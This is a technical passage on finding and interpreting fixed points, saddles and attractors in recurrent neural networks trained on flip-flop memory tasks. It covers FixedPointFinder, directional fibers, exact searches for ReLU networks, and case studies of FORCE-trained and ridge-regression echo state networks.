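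The ghost can hold a state for a long time if $a$ is small. A state takes about $2\pi/\sqrt{a}$ time units to pass the ghost, or about 630 for $a = 0.0001$, so on a trial of 100 time units the ghost would look like a memory. Its $q$ is only $a^2/4 = 2.5 \times 10^{-9}$, so whether it counts as a fixed point depends on the researcher's cutoff.

| Value of $q$ | Speed | Distance covered in 100 time units at that speed |
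|---|---|---|
| $10^{-4}$ | 0.014 | 1.4 |
| $10^{-8}$ | 0.00014 | 0.014 |
| $10^{-10}$ | 0.000014 | 0.0014 |
| $10^{-12}$ | 0.0000014 | 0.00014 |

*Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024) uses a cutoff of $10^{-8}$, which would include this ghost, and accurately calls its results approximate fixed points. The cutoff of $10^{-10}$ in *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) would exclude it. *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks* (2026) instead accepts points whose speed is orders of magnitude below the speeds of the network's normal operation. This relative rule seems the better choice for explaining behaviour because it accounts for the network's own time scale. It can't establish that a memory is permanent, but *Implementing Inductive bias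 for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) points out that training on finite trials gives no reason to expect permanence.

### FixedPointFinder

Golub and Sussillo packaged the procedure as FixedPointFinder, which works with networks built in the software libraries PyTorch or TensorFlow. It also accepts any differentiable function that maps an input and a previous state to a new state. The user supplies the network, a set of starting states and the constant input to study, which is zero for the flip-flop task. The software runs the minimisations and returns the points it found with their Jacobians. It can also plot the points alongside the network's trajectories. The included example trains a 16-unit LSTM, a type of gated network, on the three-bit flip-flop task and finds eight stable fixed points and some saddles.

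The user still has to decide when a minimisation should stop and which results to keep. The documentation of rnntoolkit's *fixed points* module, a later implementation with a class of the same name, lists the main settings and their defaults:

- A tolerance on $q$ itself, $10^{-12}$.
- A tolerance on the improvement in $q$ from one iteration to the next, $10^{-20}$.
- A maximum of 5,000 iterations.
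- A distance of 0.001 below which two results count as the same point.
- A rule that discards points unusually far from the starting states, switched on by default.

A minimisation that runs out of iterations or stops improving can end at a ghost, with $q$ well above the first tolerance, so the user has to check the final values. The canns package, which also has a class of this name, adds a separate final threshold of $10^{-8}$ for this check.

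Arithmetic is single-precision by default, and single-precision numbers just below 1 are about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ apart. In a 1,000-unit network, rounding alone can then contribute something like $10^{-12}$ to $q$, so a tolerance stricter than that would have little meaning.

The merging distance can also remove real points. In the saddle-node example with $a = -10^{-8}$, the stable fixed point and the saddle are about 0.0003 apart, so a merging distance of 0.001 would combine them into one. In a flip-flop network, this could hide a memory that is close to disappearing.

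### What the search can miss

This method can miss fixed points if its starting states cover too little of the state space. For example, if the starting states for the network of three unconnected $w = 2$ units come only from trajectories in which one channel pulses at a time, at most one coordinate lies between $-0.881$ and $0.881$ at any moment, while the other two stay near $\pm 1.915$. Going downhill on $q$ from these states leads to only 20 fixed points, which are the eight corners of the cube and the twelve edge midpoints. The search misses the six face centres and the centre of the cube, however many such starting states it uses.

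The index-sum rule would reveal the gap, because the indices would add up to $8 - 12 = -4$ instead of 1. Adding trials in which two or three channels pulse together would supply the missing starting states. Simultaneous pulses are rare in randomly generated trials, so a random sample may contain few of them.

Some studies sample state space much more broadly than others. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) starts from 10,000 hidden states that its networks visited while classifying text. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* starts from six states for each of the two rhythms it examines, which are the average activity and five slightly perturbed copies of it. Those six states can show that a fixed point exists near the average activity, but they reveal little about the rest of state space.

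The cutoff for $q$ can change both the number of points a search finds and the kind of structure they form. Sussillo and Barak trained a 100-unit network to report the average of its last two input pulses, which requires it to store two continuous values. With the strictest settings they found two points, with $q$ around $10^{-21}$, and could not rule out that even these were ghosts rather than true fixed points. With a cutoff of $10^{-4}$ they found a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. The sheet, which the two points alone would not have revealed, explains how the network stores its values, because the state drifts along it very slowly compared with the length of a trial.

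The method cannot find attractors that are not points. A state moving around a cycle never stops, so $q$ stays positive everywhere on the cycle. In the earlier one-bit system whose basin boundary contains a cycle, the speed on the cycle is 1 and $q$ is 0.5. A minimisation that starts on this cycle moves inward to the repeller at the origin. Long forward runs from many states would detect a stable cycle, but they would miss this one because it attracts only states exactly on the boundary.

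Even with a complete list of fixed points, an analyst must choose which one to linearise around. Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), who worked on an alternative to fixed-point analysis, name this choice as one of the method's difficulties. A trajectory between two memories moves from near one fixed point to near another, and the linear approximation at either may be poor in between.

### Directional fibers

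Katz and Reggia (2016), in *Identifying Fixed Points in Recurrent Neural Networks using Directional Fibers*, follow a curve through state space instead of minimising $q$. They work with the discrete tanh network without inputs or constants, where a state $\mathbf{v}$ changes by $f(\mathbf{v}) = \tanh(W\mathbf{v}) - \mathbf{v}$ in one step. For a chosen direction $\mathbf{c}$, the directional fiber is the set of all states that satisfy

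$$f(\mathbf{v}) = \alpha\,\mathbf{c}$$

for some number $\alpha$. These are the states where the network moves along $\mathbf{c}$, in either sense, or does not move at all. There are $N$ equations and $N + 1$ unknowns, so the solutions normally form curves. Every fixed point solves the equation with $\alpha = 0$ and therefore lies on the fiber, whatever $\mathbf{c}$ is.

The two-variable system from the first section, with fixed points at $(0, 0)$ and $\pm(1, 1/2)$, illustrates the idea. For $\mathbf{c} = (1, 0)$, the fiber is the straight line $x_2 = x_1/2$, where the velocity is horizontal. Along this line $\alpha = (1 - x_1^2)\,x_1/2$, which is zero at $x_1 = -1$, 0 and 1. Following the line from one attractor leads through the saddle to the other. The direction $(0, 1)$ would be a bad choice because its fiber consists of three lines that cross, and at a crossing there is more than one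 path to follow. Katz and Reggia's method requires a direction that avoids such cases.

In a large network, the algorithm repeatedly takes a short step along the curve's tangent, then uses Newton's method to return to the curve. For an invertible $W$, Katz and Reggia derive a step length at which Newton's method provably reaches the point that a continuous traversal would have reached. With steps of this length, the traversal cannot accidentally jump to another part of the fiber or turn back.

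They also replace the arbitrary cutoff on speed with an upper bound on the rounding error in $f(\mathbf{v})$, computed for each state. If the computed change exceeds this bound in any coordinate, the state cannot be a fixed point. A state that passes might still be a very slow point whose change is too small to distinguish from rounding error.

The guarantee applies to each step along the curve, but it does not ensure that the traversal finds every fixed point. On one of Katz and Reggia's 64-unit test networks, the traversal found 694 fixed points that a conventional solver missed, while the solver found 476 that the traversal missed. The network therefore had at least 1,170 fixed points, and each method missed hundreds of them. Since every fixed point lies on the fiber, the points the traversal missed were presumably on separate pieces of it or on parts the traversal had not reached. Katz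 and Reggia knew of no method that could efficiently and precisely find all the fixed points of an arbitrary network.

### Exact solutions in piecewise-linear networks

Every fixed point can be listed when a network's units are piecewise linear. One example is a discrete-time one-bit unit that multiplies its previous value by $w$ and clips the result to the range from $-1$ to 1. It has a middle region, where nothing is clipped, and an outer region on each side. The update is linear within each region, and solving it gives a candidate fixed point at 0 in the middle region and at $\pm 1$ in the outer regions. A candidate is real only if it lies in the region whose equation produced it. The outer regions begin at $\pm 1/w$, so the candidates at $\pm 1$ are real when $w$ is above 1. Otherwise they are "virtual", and only the fixed point at 0 exists.

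For a network of ReLUs the calculation is the same with matrices. In the region with activation pattern $\sigma$, the update is $\mathbf{z}_t = F_\sigma \mathbf{z}_{t-1} + \mathbf{b}$, where the matrix $F_\sigma$ depends on which ReLUs are active and $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant vector. The candidate is

$$\mathbf{z}^*_\sigma = (I - F_\sigma)^{-1}\mathbf{b},$$

provided the inverse exists. Solving every region and discarding the virtual candidates gives all the isolated fixed points, saddles included, with no starting states and no cutoff. The difficulty is the number of regions. With $M$ ReLUs there are up to $2^M$, or about $1.8 \times 10^{19}$ for 64.

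*Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues, 2023) introduced SCYFI, a search algorithm that avoids trying every region. It picks a region at random and solves for that region's candidate fixed point. If the candidate lies in a different region, SCYFI moves there and solves again, until a candidate lies in the region it was solved for or the attempt reaches its iteration limit. It then restarts in another region. SCYFI also finds cycles, by solving for a sequence of $k$ regions that the state visits in turn. Each point or cycle it returns is exact up to rounding, but the search can stop before finding them all.

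Pals, Sağtekin and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data*, obtain a guaranteed complete list for low-rank networks. If the recurrent weight matrix has rank $R$, every fixed point without input lies in a subspace of $R$ dimensions. Each of the $N$ ReLUs cuts this subspace with one flat boundary, and $N$ such cuts produce at most

$$\sum_{r=0}^{R} \binom{N}{r}$$

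regions. For 64 units and rank 3 this is 43,745, each requiring the solution of only three equations. A computer can do that quickly. The number grows as $N^R$, however, so the method becomes expensive again at moderate rank.

Pals and colleagues compared the two approaches on a network trained to remember an angle, which had 17 fixed points. Given the same number of matrix inversions as the exact method, SCYFI generally did not find all 17 in 20 independent runs. They note that SCYFI could be faster on other networks, because its convergence depends on the network's dynamics. They also show that the two methods can be combined by restricting SCYFI's search to the regions a low-rank network can reach.

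Limiting the number of ReLUs also keeps the calculation small. Tamura and Tanaka did this in the flip-flop networks that they later reduced to simpler ones. Ten ReLUs, for example, give at most 1,024 regions to solve, however many linear units the network has. Most flip-flop studies use tanh or gated networks, whose response curves have no straight segments, so these exact methods do not apply to them directly. If a search of one of those networks doesn't find an expected saddle, the saddle may not exist or the search may have missed it.

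## The first case study: one network of 1,000 units

Sussillo and Barak found fixed points in their 1,000-unit network that explain how it flips a bit, but their list of fixed points cannot be complete. Some of their findings also result from the training method, which changed only 3,000 of the network's weights.

### A random network with a feedback loop

Sussillo and Abbott (2009), in *Generating Coherent Patterns of Activity from Chaotic Neural Networks*, had earlier trained a network of 1,200 units on a four-bit version of the task, in which each bit had one input channel to switch it on and another to switch it off. They stated that the trained network must have 16 fixed-point attractors, one for each combination of bits. They inferred this number from the task and did not report searching for the points.

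Sussillo and Barak used three bits and did search. Their network is an echo state network, a large recurrent network whose random internal connections stay as they are while training adjusts only the readout. It also has a feedback loop that sends the outputs back to the units:

$$\frac{d\mathbf{x}}{dt} = -\mathbf{x} + J\mathbf{r} + W^{FB}\mathbf{z} + B\mathbf{u}, \qquad \mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{r}, \qquad \mathbf{r} = \tanh(\mathbf{x}).$$

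Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the vector of three outputs, $W$ contains the readout weights, and $W^{FB}$ contains the feedback weights. The entries of $J$ are random numbers with mean zero and variance $g^2/N$, so $g$ sets the strength of the internal connections. Training changes only $W$, which has 3 × 1,000 entries.

Without the feedback loop, training the readout weights would change the outputs but not the network's activity, so the network could not form new attractors.

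### FORCE learning

The same loop makes training difficult. A change in $W$ alters the outputs at once, then alters them again when the changed outputs feed back into the network, so a change that reduces the error now may increase it later. Jaeger and Haas, who introduced this kind of training in 2004, avoided the problem by feeding back the correct outputs during training instead of the network's actual outputs.

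Sussillo and Abbott's method, FORCE learning, leaves the actual outputs in the loop but keeps their errors small from the start. (The name stands for "first-order reduced and controlled error".) Consider one output with readout weights $\mathbf{w}$ and target $f$. At each update, the algorithm measures the error $e = \mathbf{w}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{r} - f$ and changes the weights by

$$\Delta\mathbf{w} = -e\,P\mathbf{r}, \qquad P = \Big(\sum \mathbf{r}\mathbf{r}^{\mathsf T} + \alpha I\Big)^{-1}.$$

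The sum runs over all the activities sampled so far, including the current ones, and $\alpha$ is a constant, usually between 1 and 100. This is the recursive least-squares algorithm, which updates $P$ at each step without inverting a matrix.

Immediately after an update, the error is $e\,(1 - \mathbf{r}^{\mathsf T}P\mathbf{r})$. If the weights start at zero, the first update leaves a fraction $\alpha/(\alpha + \mathbf{r}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{r})$ of the error. With $\alpha = 1$ and activities of about 0.5 in size, $\mathbf{r}^{\mathsf T}\mathbf{r}$ is about 250 in a network of 1,000 units, so this update removes more than 99% of the error. Frequent updates then keep the error small. The weights have to change rapidly at first, but less and less as training goes on. Training ends when fixed weights can keep the error small without further updates.

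The matrix $P$ also protects what the network has already learned, which matters here because a three-bit network must keep eight attractors. It gives each direction of activity its own learning rate, which falls as the network's activity varies along that direction. *One step back, two steps forward* (2018) compares FORCE with least mean squares, a simpler rule, on a small memory task. Under both rules, a new attractor appeared after each training trial, but it survived the next trial only under FORCE.

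Leaving output errors in the feedback loop during training helps make the attractors stable. At a memory state, a small error in the output returns through the feedback and either dies away or grows. A network that receives only correct feedback during training is not exposed to its own errors, so training cannot correct the ones that would grow. Sussillo and Abbott tested this by feeding back mixtures of the actual output and the target while a network learned a periodic signal. Most of the trained networks were stable only when the target made up less than about 15% of the mixture.

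FORCE can also train networks that are chaotic before training, meaning that tiny differences between hidden states grow quickly. Without input or feedback, activity in a large random network dies out if $g$ is below 1 and is chaotic if $g$ is above 1. Sussillo and Abbott usually chose $g = 1.5$ because chaotic networks learned faster and more accurately, as long as the feedback was strong enough to suppress the chaos during training, but their four-bit memory used $g = 1$. Sussillo and Barak do not report $g$ for the three-bit network, although its value affects how many fixed points the network is likely to have.

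### Why three readouts make a rank-3 change

Substituting $\mathbf{z} = W\mathbf{r}$ into the network's equation combines the internal connections and the feedback into one term:

$$J\mathbf{r} + W^{FB}\mathbf{z} = (J + W^{FB}W)\,\mathbf{r}.$$

The trained network therefore behaves like one without feedback whose recurrent weight matrix is $J + W^{FB}W$. Sussillo and Abbott (2012), in *Transferring Learning from External to Internal Weights in Echo-State Networks*, give the same formula for a network with one output, where the added matrix has rank one. With three outputs, $W^{FB}$ has three columns and $W$ has three rows, so their product has rank at most 3. This product can alter all one million entries of the matrix, but the input it adds lies in the three-dimensional space spanned by the columns of $W^{FB}$. DePasquale, Cueva and colleagues (2018), in *full-FORCE*, point out that the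 change in the recurrent weights is further restricted because it is tied to the change in the readout.

One consequence is that training cannot choose where the memory states lie. Suppose the network rests at a memory state whose outputs are exactly $\mathbf{z}^*$, for example $(1, -1, 1)$. Its hidden state must then satisfy

$$\mathbf{x}^* = J\tanh(\mathbf{x}^*) + W^{FB}\mathbf{z}^*.$$

The trained weights $W$ do not appear in this equation, so the random matrices determine the possible solutions before training begins, as *One step back, two steps forward* explains for its own memory task. Training determines whether a candidate state is a fixed point, which requires $W\tanh(\mathbf{x}^*) = \mathbf{z}^*$, and whether that fixed point is stable. The first requirement is easy to meet, because it places only eight conditions on each output's 1,000 weights. Stability is harder to achieve,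 because the network must also correct small deviations around each state.

Sussillo and Barak stress that they did not design the network to have eight attractors with saddles between them. This is true of the saddles and the attractors' stability, but the architecture encouraged a cube-like arrangement before any learning. The output feedback supplies a different constant input at each memory state, and these eight inputs, $W^{FB}\mathbf{z}^*$, form the corners of a skewed box. A network without this feedback would give stronger evidence that the task itself favours a cube-like arrangement.

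### The 26 fixed points

The 600 starting states, all taken from trajectories between memory states, led to 26 distinct fixed points. Eight are stable, one for each memory state, and two have four unstable directions each. Sussillo and Barak do not state how many saddles of index 1 they found, but they describe no other kind of point, so subtraction leaves 16. The table compares these numbers with those for the 27-point grid of three independent units.

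| Index | Fixed points in the ideal grid | Fixed points found in the 2013 network | Contribution of the found points to the index sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | +8 |
| 1 | 12 | 16 | −16 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | +2 |
| Total | 27 | 26 | −6 |

Counting a saddle's unstable directions does not show where they lead, so Sussillo and Barak started the network just off each saddle along its unstable direction and let it run. The trajectories led to memory states. When the two sides of an index-1 saddle lead to different memories, the saddle must lie on the boundary between their basins, because some states arbitrarily close to it go to one memory and some go to the other.

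### Varying the size of a pulse

Sussillo and Barak chose the starting positions for these runs, so the runs do not show whether input pulses bring the network near the saddles. To test this more directly, they studied the transition from $(-1, -1, -1)$ to $(1, -1, -1)$ and raised the amplitude of the pulse on the first channel in small steps from 0 to its normal value of 1. As the amplitude rose, the trajectories came closer to a saddle, until the network made the transition to the new memory. Sussillo and Barak concluded that the saddle mediates this transition.

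The saddle mediates a transition through its stable manifold, which separates the states that flow to one memory from those that flow to the other. The fixed points are those of the network with zero input, so they do not govern its motion during a pulse. The pulse pushes the state, and when it ends, the network's own dynamics take the state to the attractor on its side of the manifold. At some threshold amplitude, the pulse would leave the state exactly on the manifold, and the state would flow into the saddle and stay there. If the amplitude is near the threshold, the state ends up near the manifold, approaches the saddle, slows down, and then leaves along the unstable direction towards one of the two memories.

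The two-variable system from the first section has its saddle at the origin. A push to the right from $(-1, -1/2)$ flips the bit if it ends beyond about $x_1 = 0.35$. When a push ends near this boundary, moving its endpoint ten times closer to the boundary makes the later path pass about six times closer to the saddle and lengthens the transition by about 6.3 time units.

A large push can instead carry the state all the way to $(1, -1/2)$, from which it moves straight up to the other attractor at $(1, 1/2)$. The state stays at least 0.5 away from the saddle during and after the push. A full-size pulse in the 1,000-unit network could cross the boundary far from the saddle in the same way. The graded-pulse test therefore shows that the saddle's stable manifold forms the part of the boundary that decides this transition, but not that the network passes close to the saddle whenever it flips the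 bit in normal operation.

The direction of a push matters as well as its size, and the saddle's position alone does not determine the best direction. Dabholkar and Barak showed this in their three-unit network trained on the two-bit task. They estimated the whole boundary and used it to find a push just large enough to reach another memory. A push of the same size aimed straight at that memory's fixed point did not cross the boundary.

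Sussillo and Barak reported the graded-pulse test for one of the 24 one-bit transitions. The network's equation implies the same result for a second. The equation has no constant terms, and $\tanh(-x) = -\tanh(x)$, so reversing the sign of every activity and input reverses the velocity. A negative pulse that takes the network from $(1, 1, 1)$ to $(-1, 1, 1)$ must therefore produce a mirror image of the tested trajectory. For the other 22 transitions, the evidence is the positions of the saddles and the paths leading away from them.

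### Why the list must be incomplete

Because of this mirror symmetry, the origin must be a fixed point when the input is zero, and every other fixed point $\mathbf{x}$ must have a counterpart at $-\mathbf{x}$. The total must therefore be odd. The search found 26, so it missed at least one.

The index-sum rule, which Sussillo and Barak did not apply, shows that their search missed more fixed points. The 26 points they found contribute $8 - 16 + 2 = -6$, but the total must be 1, so the missing points must add 7. Only points of even index contribute $+1$, so at least seven such points are missing and the network has at least 33 fixed points.

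The six face centres of the ideal grid, which have index 2, would account for most of the difference, since adding them brings the sum to 0. If the origin is the seventh missing point, it must then have an even index, whereas the centre of the ideal grid has index 3. If the origin has an odd index, the search missed at least nine points. A missing point of even index could have index 0, which would make it a ninth attractor. Such an attractor would probably lie far from the network's usual trajectories, because the network performed the task well.

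The extra saddles are another reason to expect missing points of index 2. Sussillo and Barak found 16 index-1 saddles, but a cube has only 12 edges, and they noted that two attractors can have more than one saddle between them. A system with two variables can have this arrangement:

$$\frac{dz}{dt} = z - z^3, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = y(1 - y^2 - 4z^2).$$

It has attractors at $z = \pm 1$, $y = 0$, and the line $z = 0$ separates their basins. Two index-1 saddles lie on this line, at $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. States on the line flow to the first saddle if $y$ is positive and to the second if $y$ is negative. The origin lies between the saddles and is unstable in both directions, so it has index 2. The sum is $2 - 2 + 1 = 1$.

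The same reasoning usually applies in higher dimensions. Index-1 saddles act as attractors for states on the boundary, so when two of them share a connected piece of boundary, something must separate the states that flow to each. This is normally a point of index 2, but it can also be a cycle. The 2013 list has no point of index 2, whereas the flip-flop networks that Maheswaranathan and colleagues later trained had saddles of index 1, 2 and 3.

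The choice of starting states probably explains much of the gap, because trajectories between memory states tend to pass near the saddles that separate neighbouring memories. The list is therefore more reliable for explaining ordinary bit flips than for describing the whole network.

### Redundant saddles and points with no obvious use

Sussillo and Barak write that, unlike their network, Hopfield networks designed to store eight patterns have no such redundant saddles. They cite earlier work by Hopfield and Tank for this and did not search a designed network themselves. The contrast may hold for particular designs, but symmetric connections do not rule out redundant saddles in general. The energy landscape of a symmetric network can have two saddles between the same two valleys, one on each side of a peak.

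Unstable points without an obvious role also occur outside trained flip-flop networks. Essex and colleagues followed an 81-unit Hopfield network as it learned, then mapped its fixed points at the end. They call saddles with one unstable direction "useful" because their manifolds can form the boundaries between basins. The network also had other saddles and unstable points that they did not call useful.

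In the 2013 network, the two index-4 points are the ones for which Sussillo and Barak saw no obvious use. Trajectories that start just off each point appear to lead to three memory states. The two points are presumably mirror images of each other.

They may be left over from the random network that existed before training. Stubenrauch, Keup and colleagues (2022), in *The Distribution of Unstable Fixed Points in Chaotic Neural Networks*, calculated how many fixed points a random tanh network has on average. Without input, and for $g$ slightly above 1, the number grows roughly as

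$$e^{(2/3)^4 (g-1)^3 N}.$$

For 1,000 units, this gives about 1 fixed point at $g = 1.1$ and about 200 at $g = 1.3$, if the approximation still holds when $g$ is that far from 1. Stubenrauch and colleagues numerically found about 40,000 fixed points in a network of only 100 units with much stronger connections ($g = 4$) and a weak random constant input. A search from 600 starting states can find at most 600 fixed points.

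The theory also predicts that these points are unstable when the random network is large and chaotic. *On the relationship between equilibria and dynamics in large, random neuronal networks* (2025) reports exponentially many saddles in a related model, where the number of unstable directions at a saddle is typically a small fraction of the number of units. A point with four unstable directions out of 1,000 would fit that description.

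Training adds a rank-3 matrix but leaves the random matrix $J$ in place, so some of the original fixed points could survive, most likely where the feedback is weak. *Dynamics of random recurrent networks with correlated low-rank structure* (2019) examines random networks with a constant feedback signal. When $g$ is above 1, a signal above some minimum strength stabilises the network and leaves it with a single stable fixed point. In the flip-flop network, all three outputs are at full strength at the memory states, but near the origin the outputs and the feedback are close to zero, so the random connections have more influence. If $g$ was well above 1, the region around the centre of the cube could contain many unstable points that the search never approached. Sussillo and Abbott noted that a network may still have chaotic trajectories after successful FORCE training.

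### How far one network can be generalised

Sussillo and Barak's published analysis of one flip-flop network shows that training can produce stable memory states with saddles between them, even when nobody specifies the saddles. With only one network, they could not determine how often this happens or compare different random connections, values of $g$ or training methods.

Their other two examples address only part of this problem. They trained one network to generate sine waves and another to compute a moving average, using an algorithm that adjusted all the weights and constant terms. They could also explain those networks with fixed-point analysis, so the method does not depend on FORCE. But the flip-flop solution came only from a FORCE-trained network with output feedback.

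The network's size and randomness may also have made its solution more complicated than the task requires. DePasquale and colleagues note that FORCE networks can need many more units than networks trained by gradient-based methods, and that their random connections can make their activity overly complex. Sussillo and Barak used 1,000 units for a task that Golub and Sussillo's example network later learned with 16. Training all the weights would remove the restriction to a rank-3 change, and adding constant terms would generally break the mirror symmetry. A network with both changes need not have the same redundant saddles or the two index-4 points, even if it still stores its memories at eight stable fixed points.

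## Pulses, noise and errors in a trained two-bit network

Sussillo and Barak raised the size of a pulse in small steps for only one of the 24 transitions in their network. Ceni and colleagues trained echo state networks on two bits instead of three, which left few enough transitions to examine them all. They measured how far the state must move to trigger each transition, and traced some output errors to attractors that the task does not need.

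In this version of the task, a pulse arrives at each step with probability 0.1. Each pulse is on only one channel, and the four possible pulses are equally likely. The table shows what a network must do in each of the 20 combinations of memory state and input.

| Memory state | No pulse | + on channel 1 | − on channel 1 | + on channel 2 | − on channel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | stays | stays | (−1, 1) | stays | (1, −1) |
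| (1, −1) | stays | stays | (−1, −1) | (1, 1) | stays |
| (−1, 1) | stays | (1, 1) | stays | stays | (−1, −1) |
| (−1, −1) | stays | (1, −1) | stays | (−1, 1) | stays |

Only eight cases change the memory. In eight others, a pulse arrives but the network must keep its memory unchanged. No pulse should flip both bits, so any of the four diagonal transitions, such as (1, 1) to (−1, −1), is an error.

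### Training by ridge regression

The networks have 500 units and feed their outputs back to the units, as the 2013 network does, but they run in discrete time:

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \tanh(J\mathbf{x}_{t-1} + W^{FB}\mathbf{z}_{t-1} + B\mathbf{u}_t + \boldsymbol{\epsilon}_t), \qquad \mathbf{z}_t = W\mathbf{x}_t.$$

Here $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}_t$ is random noise. Ceni and colleagues set 95% of the entries of $J$ to zero and scaled the rest so that the largest eigenvalue has modulus 0.9. Without input or feedback, small activity in such a network dies out, so the untrained network cannot hold a bit for long.

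For training, they ran the network for 50,000 steps with the correct outputs in the feedback loop. They then calculated the readout weights in one step by ridge regression:

$$W^{\mathsf T} = (X^{\mathsf T}X + \lambda^2 I)^{-1}X^{\mathsf T}Y.$$

Each row of $X$ is the hidden state at one step, and the same row of $Y$ contains the correct outputs. The resulting weights minimise the squared error plus $\lambda^2$ times the sum of the squared weights. After training, the network's own outputs replace the correct ones in the feedback loop, which amounts to a rank-2 change in the recurrent matrix.

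Unlike FORCE learning, this method does not feed the network's own errors back into it during training. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 trained the networks only slightly to correct deviations. The constant $\lambda$ also seems to matter. Ceni and colleagues mention unpublished results in which networks trained with too small a value have many attractors, plausibly because a smaller $\lambda$ allows larger readout weights, which change the recurrent matrix more and can create more fixed points.

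### Attractors joined by pushes

Ceni and colleagues describe a trained network as an excitable network attractor. This is a graph whose nodes are stable fixed points, joined by connections that a large enough push sets off. A connection of amplitude $\delta$ runs from $\mathbf{p}_i$ to $\mathbf{p}_j$ if some state within distance $\delta$ of $\mathbf{p}_i$ lies in the basin of $\mathbf{p}_j$. The excitability threshold is the smallest distance at which this begins to happen:

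$$\delta_{\text{th}} = \inf_{\mathbf{x} \in \mathcal{A}_j} |\mathbf{x} - \mathbf{p}_i|,$$

where $\mathcal{A}_j$ is the basin of $\mathbf{p}_j$. In the two-variable system from the first section, the threshold from $(-1, -1/2)$ to the other attractor is about 1.10. A push straight to the right has to be longer, about 1.35, because it does not take the shortest route to the boundary.

In a heteroclinic network, the nodes are saddles rather than stable fixed points. The state lingers near one saddle, then leaves along its unstable manifold, which leads to the next. Ashwin, Fadera and Postlethwaite (2024), in *Network attractors and nonlinear dynamics of neural computation*, assign such connections a threshold of zero because the state moves on without a push. This is useful for modelling sequences, but a flip-flop built this way would lose its memory between pulses. Ashwin and Postlethwaite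 (2020), in *Excitable Networks for Finite State Computation with Continuous Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, also point out that arbitrarily small changes to the equations destroy heteroclinic connections unless a symmetry or similar structure protects them. Excitable connections survive small changes because the stable fixed points and their basins shift only slightly.

Such graphs can be designed directly. In *Designing heteroclinic and excitable networks in phase space*, Ashwin and Postlethwaite (2015) built an excitable network from any directed graph in which no node connects to itself. Their 2020 construction needs only a standard continuous-time recurrent network with one unit per state, but it excludes graphs where two nodes connect in both directions. Every flip-flop transition has a reverse, so the 2020 construction does not cover the task.

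### Extracting the graph from a trajectory

In a 500-unit network, the shortest way out of a basin may lie in a direction that no pulse ever pushes. Ceni and colleagues therefore measure thresholds only along directions that pulses use. Their algorithm has five steps:

1. Run the trained network on the task and minimise $q$ from a sample of the states it visits. Group results of the same index into clusters and keep one fixed point from each.
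2. For each stable fixed point, collect the jumps that the hidden state makes when a pulse arrives, using only jumps that start nearby.
3. Apply principal component analysis to these jumps. The leading components span the "local switching subspace" of that fixed point.
4. Place a regular grid of states in this subspace, centred on the fixed point, and run the network from each one with zero input until it settles.
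5. Take the distance from the fixed point to the nearest grid state that settles at $\mathbf{p}_j$ as the threshold of the connection to $\mathbf{p}_j$.

Their formal definition of this "input-driven" threshold counts only the states that the network can reach from $\mathbf{p}_i$ in one step under an allowed input. The task has five inputs, so there are at most five such states, and the definition gives the length of a successful pulse's jump. The grid is more useful because it measures the distance to the boundary. Comparing that distance with the length of the jump would show whether a pulse clears the boundary easily or barely.

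Distance alone can be misleading, as in their designed two-unit network. From $(1, 1)$, the threshold is 1.39 to a neighbouring memory and 1.42 to the opposite one, which the state should never reach directly. These thresholds are nearly equal because all four basins meet at the origin. In the other direction, from a mixed memory to one whose bits agree, the threshold is only 0.49. In their four-unit design, the thresholds are 0.83 for the needed connections and 1.19 for the diagonal ones. The ratio of the second to the first is close to $\sqrt{2}$, as expected when two independent blocks must both cross a boundary.

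Ceni and colleagues also calculate an "effective excitability":

$$\beta_{ij} = \frac{\nu_{ij}}{\delta_{ij}}.$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is the threshold measured on the grid, and $\nu_{ij}$ is the fraction of the grid states not returning to $\mathbf{p}_i$ that settle at $\mathbf{p}_j$. If 1,000 grid states do not return to $\mathbf{p}_i$, 400 of them settle at $\mathbf{p}_j$ and the nearest of those 400 is 4 units away, then $\beta_{ij} = 0.4/4 = 0.1$. The measure is only a rough guide to which connections the network will use, because pulses land in a few places rather than evenly across the grid.

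The grid was much coarser for the trained networks than for the designed ones. The designed networks had 223 grid points along each side of a square of side 4, with neighbouring points about 0.02 apart. The trained networks had 12 points along each side of a cube of side 18, or 1,728 states for each attractor, with neighbouring points about 1.6 apart. The thresholds measured for the trained networks are therefore approximate, and the grid could miss a narrow basin.

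In an accurate trained network, the diagonal connections had significantly higher thresholds than the needed ones, so the state had to move further in the switching subspace to flip both bits than to flip one.

### An error near step 13,200

Another trained network had a mean squared error of about 0.001, but its output was visibly wrong around step 13,200 of a test. Ceni and colleagues found that the network had six stable fixed points, two more than the four memory states. The proper attractor for $(-1, -1)$ had outputs $(-1.03, -1.07)$, while one of the extra attractors had outputs $(-0.84, -0.40)$. The connection from the proper attractor to this extra one had a relatively high effective excitability, and Ceni and colleagues attribute the error to this transition.

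The correct output for both attractors is $(-1, -1)$, so the push most likely came from a negative pulse that should have changed nothing. The state crossed into a neighboring, unwanted basin instead of returning to its attractor.

The error was less serious than a lost memory, because both outputs still had the right sign. The extra attractors act as inaccurate duplicates of a memory state. They were most strongly connected to the correct attractors, so later pulses tended to return the network to normal operation. This network has the same mirror symmetry as the 2013 network, so the second extra attractor is presumably the mirror image of the first, with outputs $(0.84, 0.40)$.

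The mean squared error can stay low despite this fault. An otherwise perfect network could spend about one step in 200 to 400 at these attractors and still score 0.001, depending on whether the score averages or adds the errors of the two outputs. A list of fixed points would have included the extra attractors, but would not have shown whether pulses could reach them or from which memory. Ceni and colleagues do not report how many of their trained networks had such attractors, so the example does not show how common this kind of error is.

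### Noise

A flip-flop needs thresholds low enough for pulses to cross but too high for noise. Ashwin and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between sensitivity and robustness, and note that noise can still cause a transition if the network runs long enough, even when the threshold is well placed.

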